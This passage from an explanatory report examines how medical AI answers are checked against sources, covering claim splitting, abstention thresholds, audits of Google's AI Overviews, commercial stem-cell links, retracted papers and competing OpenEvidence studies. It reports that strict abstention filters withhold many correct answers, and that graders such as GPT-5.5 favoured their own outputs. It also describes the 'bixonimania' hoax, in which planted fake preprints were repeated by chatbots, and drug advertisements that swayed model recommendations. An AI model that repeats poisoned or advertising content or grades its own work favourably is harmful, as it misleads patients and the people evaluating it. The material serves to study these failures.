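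This did more to prevent irrelevant references than to ensure that references supported the claims. In the audit of 200 citations that found almost no contradictions, only 53% of the claims followed directly from the cited abstracts, and most of the rest were on the same subject but went beyond them. When the team planted false evidence in the graph, the system resisted it 80% of the time. The remaining cases show that any method that relies on its corpus can fail when the corpus is wrong. If the leaflet for alendronic acid wrongly gave ten minutes, a checker would approve statement 4, and it would also change the right time in a draft to the wrong one.

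### When the checker makes the same mistake

Vladika and colleagues used the same model in each run to write the answer, split it into claims and judge those claims, and so did Chung and colleagues. A model that misunderstands a passage while writing may misunderstand it again while judging.

Asking the model several times doesn't necessarily help. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters answer each medical exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of these they were wrong. The researchers then showed the model evidence against its answer and asked again. Across their tests, wrong answers changed 14% to 27% of the time and right ones 3% to 6%. The challenge therefore helped to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but most wrong answers didn't change.

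A judge can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Researchers often publish several papers about one trial, which don't independently confirm each other. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a report on a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. The model correctly identified which of two further papers came from a different trial ten times out of ten. But when weighing the evidence for the drug, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation five times out of five. The same thing happened with two other treatments. In two later examples, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none.

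### What splitting loses

Splitting an answer into claims helps isolate an unsupported detail in an otherwise sound sentence, the usual fault in the quotation test by Zhang and colleagues. But it can separate a detail from the condition that makes it true. Doctors prescribe alendronic acid for osteoporosis as either 70 mg once a week or 10 mg every day. Suppose a draft recommends 70 mg every day, seven times the usual amount. A careless split produces "The dose is 70 mg" and "She takes it every day". Each statement matches a real way of taking the drug, so both could pass.

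Splitting an answer into claims can remove the patient's age in the same way. The instructions for splitting answers in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) include an example about giving an 80-year-old nothing by mouth until doctors have ruled out a risk of stroke. The resulting statement refers only to "a patient with suspected TIA" (a brief stroke-like attack). If the right advice depended on age, the checker could not tell from this statement whether the advice was correct.

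*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps such conditions attached. It would store "alendronic acid, dose, 70 mg" with "once a week" as a qualifier, check the two together, and mark any part that is wrong. On biographies of well-known people, its scores were closer to human judgements than those of two other splitting methods, but the team didn't test it on medical answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

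Even complete and correct statements can mislead in combination. Suppose a patient developed a rash on Monday and started amoxicillin on Tuesday. A summary that mentions the amoxicillin before the rash suggests a penicillin allergy, although both events happened. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this by rearranging true events in summaries of novels and television episodes. A checker that judged facts one at a time scored 50 out of 100, which is chance level. GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text scored only 64.

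Checking each claim in an answer can't catch facts that the answer leaves out. The draft for the woman's mother doesn't mention that people who can't sit or stand upright for 30 minutes shouldn't take alendronic acid, yet all five corrected statements pass the check. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 365 real laboratory reports and found a similar gap. The models lost under 5% of the available penalty points for critical errors, but earned only 16% of the points for the recommendations that doctors expected.

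Checking for omissions requires a list of essential facts, like the must-have statements in the Yale-led study. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, several models vote on whether a summary includes each listed fact, and their votes agreed closely with those of a panel of seven doctors. This works for testing a system before release, but nobody will have written a list for a patient's new question.

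### Declining to answer

If the checker finds no support for a statement, the system can delete it or decline to answer. Deletion can create a new omission. Without statement 4, the answer about alendronic acid contains no error, but the mother may eat breakfast straight after taking the tablet.

Lack of support also doesn't show that a statement is false. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts each judged five health claims from Reddit, using ten abstracts of randomised trials per claim. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found no relevant abstract. One question in the study was whether grapefruit interferes with certain epilepsy drugs, which no randomised trial had examined. A drug label might have helped, so a system should search other kinds of sources before reporting that it found no evidence. A checker that can only answer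 "true" or "false" has no suitable verdict for a claim that still lacks evidence after that search.

Systems that abstain usually score each answer by how well the evidence supports it, and withhold answers that score below a threshold. The invented figures below show the effect on 1,000 questions, for which a system drafts 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones.

| Minimum score | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
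|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 72 | 122 |
| 0.7 | 550 | 27 | 327 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 8 | 658 |

The first threshold prevents 78 wrong answers but also withholds 122 right ones, or about 1.6 right answers for each error prevented. Raising it to 0.7 withholds about 4.6 right answers for each additional error prevented, and raising it to 0.9 withholds about 17. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as withholding a right one, 0.7 is the best of these settings. The harm of withholding an answer depends on what the person gets instead, and a referral to a pharmacist is much better than a bare refusal.

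In real systems, the loss can be even greater. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested a filter that deletes low-scoring statements and gives no answer if none remain. On general-knowledge questions, every statement was supported in 65% of GPT-6 Luna's unfiltered answers. With the strictest filter, the model answered only 17% of the questions, and 89% of those answers were fully supported. The number of fully supported answers per 100 questions therefore fell from 65 to about 15.

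The method for setting the threshold partly explains the loss. The strictest setting uses the highest score that any unsupported statement received on 30 practice questions, so one high-scoring error can raise the threshold for every other statement. The scores measure how similar a statement is to the passages, and a false statement can closely resemble a passage on the same subject. The formal definition also counts an empty answer as fully supported. The strictest filter therefore succeeds on about 98% of questions, even though it leaves most of those unanswered.

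In medicine, Wang and colleagues applied a threshold to the questions on which all eight answers agreed. Their system answered a little over half of these questions, and the error rate fell from 13.4% to 9.0%.

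## What happens when the sources are weak, commercial or false?

An answer can pass a claim-by-claim check even though its sources are weak, self-serving or invented.

### Strong evidence and relevant evidence

Medicine ranks evidence by how well the method behind it rules out other explanations for the result. Systematic reviews, in which researchers collect and assess all the studies on a question, usually come first. Next come randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, so the groups should differ only in the treatment and by luck. Observational studies rank lower because they compare people who already live differently, and some other difference between them may explain the result. Case reports and expert opinion come last. This order is a starting point, because a large, careful observational study can be more convincing than a small, badly run trial.

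Beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, shows why the order matters. Observational studies found less lung cancer among people who ate more of it. In the 1990s, two large trials gave beta-carotene supplements to people at high risk, mostly smokers, and those who took them got lung cancer more often than those who didn't.

A search for "does beta-carotene prevent lung cancer" may still return one of the older studies first. BM25 ranks text by shared words and embeddings rank it by similar meaning, but neither accounts for a study's methods. A model could then quote the older study exactly, and its answer would pass every test of whether the source supports it while encouraging a smoker to take a harmful supplement. Developers can partly correct for this in PubMed, which labels many articles by type of study, but most web pages have no such label.

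### Which sources Google's summaries use

Google's Gemini model writes summaries, called AI Overviews, that appear above the ordinary search results. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, and Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The Overviews averaged 283 words, and those with citations linked to a mean of 8.5 pages.

The team compared these pages with the first five ordinary results for the same question. Only 44.4% of the ordinary results were also among the overview's sources. The table shows each of some well-known sites' share of all the pages the team could read.

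| Site | Share of overview sources | Share of top five ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| NHS | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The overviews relied less on hospitals and the NHS and more on commercial publishers such as WebMD, though no single commercial site had a large share.

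Agnoli and colleagues also scored each page on six criteria from two established checklists for health websites, including whether the page names a qualified author, gives references, discloses funding and shows a date. Ordinary results did better on four of the six, but the gaps were small. The largest gap was in the share of pages with a qualified author or an institutional publisher, which averaged 64% for ordinary results and 59% for overview sources.

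Some of that gap comes from the mix of sites, because government and academic publishers met the criterion automatically. The comparison also favours the ordinary results because the team counted only Google's five highest-ranked pages but every page an overview cited. A list of eight or nine pages will tend to include weaker ones.

None of the six criteria measures the strength of the evidence. A page recommending beta-carotene could name its author, list its references and show its date, yet rely entirely on the older studies.

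The audit left out videos because they have no page text to score, which may be an important omission. Deda (2026), in *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, counted the sources that overviews cited for 50,807 health searches made from Berlin in December 2025. YouTube was the most cited site, with 20,621 of 465,823 citations (4.43%), but it ranked only eleventh in the ordinary results for the same searches.

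Deda works for SE Ranking, a search-marketing firm that sells tools for tracking which pages appear in AI Overviews. The firm therefore benefits if website owners believe that overviews choose sources differently from ordinary search. According to eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* (2026), Google told the Guardian that overviews favour reputable content in any format and that health authorities and licensed professionals also publish on YouTube. Google added that results from German searches don't necessarily apply elsewhere.

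Deda's own data partly support Google. Of the 25 most cited videos, 24 came from hospitals, clinics and other medical channels. But those 25 made up less than 1% of the YouTube links, and nobody checked the rest.

Another of Deda's figures is less reliable than it looks. The firm reports that government and academic sources together received only about 1% of citations. But its other numbers imply that gesundheitsinformation.de, which it describes as the German government's official health portal, received about 1.25% by itself. Deda must have counted the portal in a different category.

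### What the overviews got wrong

Agnoli and colleagues divided the overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or bullet point. About half (12,175) had a citation the team could check. Another 4,996 were factual statements with no citation, and the rest were headings, conversational text or statements whose cited pages they couldn't fully read.

A small judge model accepted 47.1% of the checkable statements, or an estimated 56.7% after correction for the judge's errors. The correction relies on only 100 hand-checked statements, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%. The standard was also lenient in one respect, because the judge passed a whole paragraph if at least half of its factual sentences had support.

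In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that advice contained it.

If uncited factual statements also count as unsupported, the supported share falls to about 40%. This figure is more useful to a reader who wants to verify the whole answer.

The team measured the quality of the answers with HealthBench's rubrics, which list points that physicians want an answer to include or avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against 41,180 of these points. In an earlier set of graded answers, its grades had agreed with physicians' grades about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

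The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. HealthBench's physicians wrote their rubrics for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than the overviews, and this probably lowered the completeness score. The overviews did well on emergencies, referring people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases, though they failed to do so in about 21.

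The measured rate of false statements depended heavily on how specific the grading criterion was. 93.4% of overviews passed a general criterion that the answer contain no factually incorrect information. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On these questions, 22.2% of overviews made at least one of the claims physicians had warned against. Even among overviews that had passed the general criterion, 28% made such a claim. A grader checking for errors in general can evidently miss one that it would catch if a physician had described it in advance.

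Overviews also lacked citations more often on questions where mistakes could do more damage. The team rated questions as high risk if they involved possible emergencies, or if leaving out detail could mislead someone making a health decision. Overviews had no citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 8.1% of medium-risk and 6.4% of low-risk ones.

Question length may explain much of this difference. Questions that produced uncited overviews averaged 74 words, compared with 41 for the others. Among single questions of up to 44 words, which are closer to what people type into Google, the figures were 7.5%, 6.5% and 4.3%.

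Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to withhold overviews when questions are too complex or risky. But in their study, overviews scored higher on high-risk questions (35.9%) than on low-risk ones (22.5%), even without the points for referring people to care. The argument for withholding them therefore has to be based on how much harm a mistake could do.

### Why better-supported answers didn't score higher

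Surprisingly, overviews with more support for their statements were no more accurate or complete. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness combined, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

Some of the relationship may have disappeared through measurement error. Random errors in either measure pull a correlation towards zero, approximately as follows:

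r_observed = r_true · √(R_support · R_score)

Each R is the reliability of a measure, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between overviews. The support measure can't be very reliable for a single overview, because each had only about four statements to check. With four statements, one wrong verdict moves the result by 25 percentage points.

If both reliabilities were 0.5, the observed correlation would be half the true one. Given the statistical uncertainty, the observed value could be as high as about 0.05, so the true one could be as high as 0.10. If both reliabilities were only 0.3, it could be about 0.17. Noisy measures could therefore hide a weak relationship, but they would have to be extremely unreliable to hide a strong one.

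Non-random errors can distort the result in either direction. For example, longer overviews scored slightly higher on the rubrics, so if the judge also tended to reject more of their statements, this would hide part of any real benefit from good support. On the shorter questions, the correlation was 0.06, which is still very weak but probably not due to chance.

The scoring rubrics may explain more of the weak link between accuracy and citation support than measurement error does. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for omitted content and 11% for stated errors. The accuracy score therefore mostly measures omissions, and citations can't support content that is missing. A correct statement that cites the wrong page also lowers the support score but not the accuracy score. The two scores could therefore be nearly unrelated even if good sources did prevent false statements.

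Agnoli and colleagues suggest other explanations. The sources may be out of date, Gemini may answer mainly from memory, or Google may attach citations after Gemini has written the answer. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these. The data also can't show whether retrieval improves the overviews, because that would require asking the same questions with and without search, as in the Yale-led experiment. Readers who find that an overview's citations check out still have almost no indication that it includes what a physician would have said.

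### Clinics and advertisements

Some sources have a financial interest in the answer. Jeremy Snyder and other researchers in Canada asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and "Are stem cells good for autism?" According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), 540 queries produced 5,025 links. Of these, 49.1% led to research institutions, 23.4% to businesses that sell treatments, and only 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

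Stem cell research is a legitimate field, but nobody has confirmed that these treatments help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy, the three conditions in the study. Many of the businesses claimed that they did. If a model says that stem cells help with autism and cites a clinic's page that promises improvement in autistic children, a support checker would approve the citation because the page supports the statement, even though the page is an advertisement.

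Businesses selling treatments accounted for 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. All six chatbots draw on the same web, so a high share of commercial links isn't inevitable. The choice of search engine and the rules for filtering results presumably matter a great deal.

These percentages are based on links, so they don't show how often a chatbot recommended treatment. A chatbot could link to a clinic while warning that the clinic's claims are unproven. But Snyder worries about how the links look to users, who see a confident statement next to what appears to be a reputable source. Parents seeking help for a child may be especially easy to mislead.

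Some businesses also seem to write pages to attract searches. Of the links to businesses, 17.3% led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that has nothing to do with stem cells. The researchers hadn't asked about this therapy, and they believe the clinics published pages on stem cells simply to appear in the results. A retrieval system that selects pages for their relevance is easy to exploit this way, because anyone can write a page that closely matches a common question.

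Labelling commercial material may not be enough to stop it from influencing a model's answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a test of 12 models with 33 physician-written cases. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. People can choose to ignore an advertisement they see on a search page, but if they read only a chatbot's recommendation, they may not know that the model received one.

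### A disease that didn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania to show students how text from the web gets into language models. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Preprints are papers shared online before other scientists have reviewed them.

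One of these, *Bixonimania* (2024), claimed to be a randomised controlled trial in which some of its fifty participants spent twelve hours a day under blue light. Its abstract gives the light's wavelength as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Other clues were much plainer. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that he works at a university that doesn't exist. The methods section states that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

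In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to people's descriptions of discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström found that chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

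The fake trial didn't appear online until 6 May 2024, so Copilot's answer in April must have drawn on the team's other texts. Copilot probably found the first posts by searching the web, rather than learning about the disease in training, because it answered so soon after they appeared.

A medical journal then published an article that cited the fake trial. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 people in India with dark circles around the eyes. Its discussion section describes bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light. Osmanovic Thunström believes this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the disease more credible to language models. The journal later retracted the article, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The preprint server withdrew the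 trial, listed under Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it.

During those two years, a citation to the trial would have passed two of Peng and Feng's three tests, because the paper existed and supported the claim that blue light causes bixonimania. A system that favoured strong evidence could have made matters worse, because the paper was labelled a randomised trial. If software ranks papers by their stated study type, a fraudulent author can raise a paper's rank by changing the label. Counting sources wouldn't have helped either, because the second source, the journal article, depended entirely on the first.

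Honest writers had no reason to mention bixonimania, so a search for the name could find only the hoax and texts that repeated it. False claims about asthma would appear alongside thousands of sound pages, so the experiment doesn't show that a few posts can change what chatbots write about a common disease. The danger is greater for new products, rare conditions and unusual combinations of treatments, because there may be few sound pages about them.

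A system could reduce this risk by treating a lack of independent sources as a warning sign. For example, it could point out that a disease appears only in unreviewed papers by one group. It would have to apply this rule carefully, because the first reports of a real new disease can also come from one group's unreviewed papers.

### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Retracted papers should be easier to avoid than undetected fakes, because each has a public notice that something is wrong with it. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tools account for retractions. Between June and September 2025, the team at the Medical University of Graz asked nine free tools about 15 retracted papers. Ten were the most cited retracted papers in the Retraction Watch database, and five were recent retractions.

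For each paper, the researchers first asked the tools for an overview of its topic and for relevant articles. They then asked for a summary of the paper, and asked whether a journal had retracted it and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, three tools designed for research, didn't do so for any of the papers.

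The first two questions are closest to ordinary use, because the person asking doesn't know that a retracted paper exists. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, and SciSpace did so for 8. The other tools fell in between. The researchers suggest that some research tools rely on databases that their developers don't regularly update with retraction records.

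With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. The test also differs from a normal search because the ten most cited papers are famous and many other texts still refer to them. But their fame should make their retractions easier to discover.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested more directly whether models warn users about retractions. They turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?" and put the questions to three models. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned a retraction in about half of the 93 answers. The questions practically named the papers, so the count of 74 doesn't measure how often the model would bring up retracted work unprompted. More worrying, ChatGPT gave no warning in over a third of the answers that used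 a retracted paper.

DeepSeek-V3 invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. It used a retracted paper only once, so a count of retracted citations alone would have made it look like the safest of the three models.

A simple software check can solve much of this problem. Before the model receives a paper, the software looks up its identifier in a list of retractions and either removes the paper or attaches the notice, so no language model has to judge whether the paper is trustworthy. The check works only after a journal or server has retracted the paper, however, and it won't flag a later paper that relied on the retracted one. The bixonimania trial had no retraction notice for most of the time it was online.

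### When people dispute the official source

One response to clinics, hoaxes and bad papers is to limit a system to sources from trusted institutions, as tools with curated collections do. Agnoli and colleagues recommend that Gemini favour academic and government sites over consumer ones. This works as long as the institutions are reliable.

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises "simple answers only from official government sources." In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects and found that it got some things right and others wrong. Gounder points out that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. These include the Centers for Disease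 Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency.

Kennedy disputes much of what medical experts advise about vaccines. On the day of the launch, he said that AI could give patients a second opinion that would be "much better informed than any doctor in the country." But a chatbot that can cite only his agencies doesn't give a second opinion on what those agencies publish. Official reports aren't always carefully sourced either. An opinion article in Medical Brief notes that a report from Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" programme appears to have cited false information.

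If a government health agency rewrote its page on a vaccine to suggest a danger that large studies have looked for and not found, a chatbot limited to that agency's pages would repeat the claim and link to a real page that fully supports it. The page would get full marks for authority on the checklist that Agnoli and colleagues used, because a government published it. Automatic updates, normally a strength of retrieval, would spread the change to every user within days, while an older model answering from its training data alone might give better advice.

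Checking the evidence an institution cites is more promising than accepting any source that disagrees, which would let the stem cell clinics back in. An agency's statement with no studies behind it is expert opinion, the lowest rank of evidence, whatever the agency's legal authority. A system could also compare the page with systematic reviews and with advice from other countries' health services, then tell the user where they disagree. Comparing health services would help only if they wrote their advice independently, which the HSE and the NHS don't always do.

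Even then, the developer has to decide what the chatbot should recommend when sources conflict. If it only presents both sides, users may think a claim with almost no evidence is as likely to be true as one supported by decades of trials. If it follows the stronger evidence, it will sometimes have to advise against the position of the user's own government. America.gov avoids that decision by excluding everyone else's sources, so users can't tell from its citations that there was a disagreement.

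## Do tools built on medical literature answer better than general chatbots?

Several companies offer doctors AI tools that also restrict their sources, in this case to medical journals and guidelines rather than government pages. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are two of the best known. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes both as drawing only on clinical sources, whereas a general chatbot answers from its training data or searches the open web.

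According to Contrary Research, OpenEvidence drew on 35 million peer-reviewed publications as of February 2025. It made content deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine* that month and with *JAMA* in June. Every answer includes references. The tool serves clinicians and turns away other requests. According to a published review titled *OpenEvidence*, a user who asks for a poem about medicine gets a message that the question is out of scope. Wolters Kluwer Health owns both UpToDate Expert AI and the reference work UpToDate.

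OpenEvidence grew by giving physicians free access and selling advertisements, and it now also makes deals with hospitals (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). In July 2026, OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, which uses a language model to give each answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design.

### References that exist

OpenEvidence seems to have solved the problem of invented references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references it returned for 150 standard prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

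General chatbots gave far fewer verifiable references than OpenEvidence in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, but only 5 of 33 from ChatGPT-4o and 3 of 40 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the others were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up. Only five of ChatGPT-4o's references were fabricated, and none of Gemini's.

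Lotan and colleagues didn't test whether the references supported the claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, also reports no fabricated citations, but does report errors in interpreting accurately cited sources. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026) describes similar results from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Paije Wilson and colleagues asked OpenEvidence about drug treatments and found that it summarised some sources inaccurately.

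### The NYU study: general models ahead

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tested whether the clinical tools gave better answers (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*). They first used 1,000 public questions, half of them multiple-choice exam questions from MedQA and half from HealthBench.

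The *Peer Review File* (2026) contains comments on the paper from *Nature Medicine*'s reviewers. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the HealthBench benchmark, as well as the model that graded the answers and one of the top-scoring models. The general models might also have been trained on the public questions. The researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites, which can add hidden instructions or cut answers short, but reached the general models through an API, a direct connection for software.

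The team replaced the single grader with a vote among three companies' models and switched to newer general models. They also added 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer.

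| System | Average rating, 100 clinicians' questions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The general models also led on both sets of public questions.

Part of the gap comes from style, since OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity. If the overall rating is a plain average of clarity, correctness, completeness and safety, its other three ratings averaged about 3.37. If the general models were also about as clear as they were correct, complete and safe, clarity would account for about 50% to 60% of OpenEvidence's deficit, depending on which general model it is compared with. The physicians didn't flag significantly more harmful content or hallucinations in any one system's answers, so the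 study shows a difference in rated quality but not in dangerous mistakes.

### The dispute over the NYU study

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology. The company alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for API access to power a competing medical AI and published the paper after being refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and hospital required. The team first submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, which may help its case, depending on when it asked for access.

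OpenEvidence's other main objection is contamination. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the test compared models trained on the questions and answers with one whose makers had chosen not to train on them. This is a reasonable objection to the public questions, and the reviewers had raised it too, but it doesn't apply to the 100 unpublished questions from NYU clinicians.

For those questions, OpenEvidence complains that the team didn't explain how it chose them. UpToDate objects that outsiders can't reproduce the sample and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The researchers released their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set. Adam Rodman, a physician who took no part in the study, nonetheless considered this the most compelling part of it. (Rodman is a senior author of the NOHARM benchmark.)

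### Real-POCQi: OpenEvidence ahead

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, and they posted the results less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on. The 620 questions, named Real-POCQi, came from physicians who had used OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14, 2026. A language model lightly reworded the questions to protect privacy.

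For each question, a physician in the matching specialty saw two unlabelled answers and chose the better one on five measures, or called them equal. The main result is a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that always wins scores 100%, and one that wins as often as it loses scores 0%. The first four columns of figures come from physicians who saw the answers without references. The last column comes from a smaller group who also saw the references.

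| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | OpenEvidence, references shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7% | −2.1% | −1.5% | −21.1% | 35.7% |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6% | 3.5% | −13.7% | −19.4% | 46.2% |
| Source quality | 38.8% | −2.7% | −14.1% | −22.1% | 59.3% |
| Verifiability | 26.2% | 0.5% | −8.6% | −18.0% | 59.7% |
| Completeness | 30.9% | 3.1% | −3.8% | −30.2% | 51.6% |

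OpenEvidence's 24.7-point accuracy margin reflects how often physicians judged its answers more accurate than a competitor's, not how many more answers it got right. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%, and about 40% were ties. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, OpenEvidence's accuracy margin fell to 9.6 points.

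Longer answers tended to do better, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence kept a 17.2-point lead in accuracy even when its answer was shorter, so length can't explain the whole result. Familiarity with OpenEvidence can't fully explain it either, because physicians without an account also preferred its answers, by 22.6 points for accuracy.

The figures for sources are harder to trust. In the main analysis, physicians judged which answer had more authoritative sources without seeing any references. They could go only by the text, such as whether it named a guideline, so the 38.8-point lead measures how well sourced the answers sounded. The physicians who saw references favoured OpenEvidence more strongly on every measure, but Feng and colleagues treated this comparison as secondary because the style of the references could reveal which system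 wrote the answer.

Physicians also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0% is none, 100% is perfect), was 9% for verifiability and between 23% and 38% for the other measures. Feng and colleagues call the higher range moderate to high, but by a common convention it is only fair. Averaging over many comparisons can still reveal a real preference, but the low figure suggests that physicians understood "easier to verify" differently. For example, one may have wanted a named guideline, and another a short answer with few claims to check.

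The typical physician took about two minutes to compare two answers on all five measures. That left little time to look anything up, so the accuracy ratings mostly reflect what the specialists already knew. UpToDate criticized the NYU study for having no rigorous standard for a correct answer, and that criticism applies here too.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
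|---|---|---|
| Source of clinicians' questions | NYU's private version of GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of those questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians grading | 12 | 149, matched by specialty |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to clinical tools | Website | API |
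| References | Not rated | Hidden from about two-thirds of physicians |
| Interests | OpenEvidence alleges that NYU was building a rival tool | OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians |

In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of system that did better. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask different tools different questions, which could give each tool an advantage on questions from its own users. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's questions were short and OpenEvidence's were far longer. But length may not be the important difference, because all 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues print are a sentence or less.

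The source of the questions can't be the only reason the two studies disagree, because both teams also used HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues had models score the HealthBench answers against fixed criteria, and the general models came out ahead. Feng and colleagues had physicians choose between two answers to 187 of the HealthBench questions, and the physicians favoured OpenEvidence by 14.1 points for accuracy.

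Peter Bonis, UpToDate's chief medical officer, argues that models used as graders favour answers that resemble their own. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same comparisons as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But the models' rankings generally matched the physicians' in putting OpenEvidence first, and differed mainly in the order of the rest.

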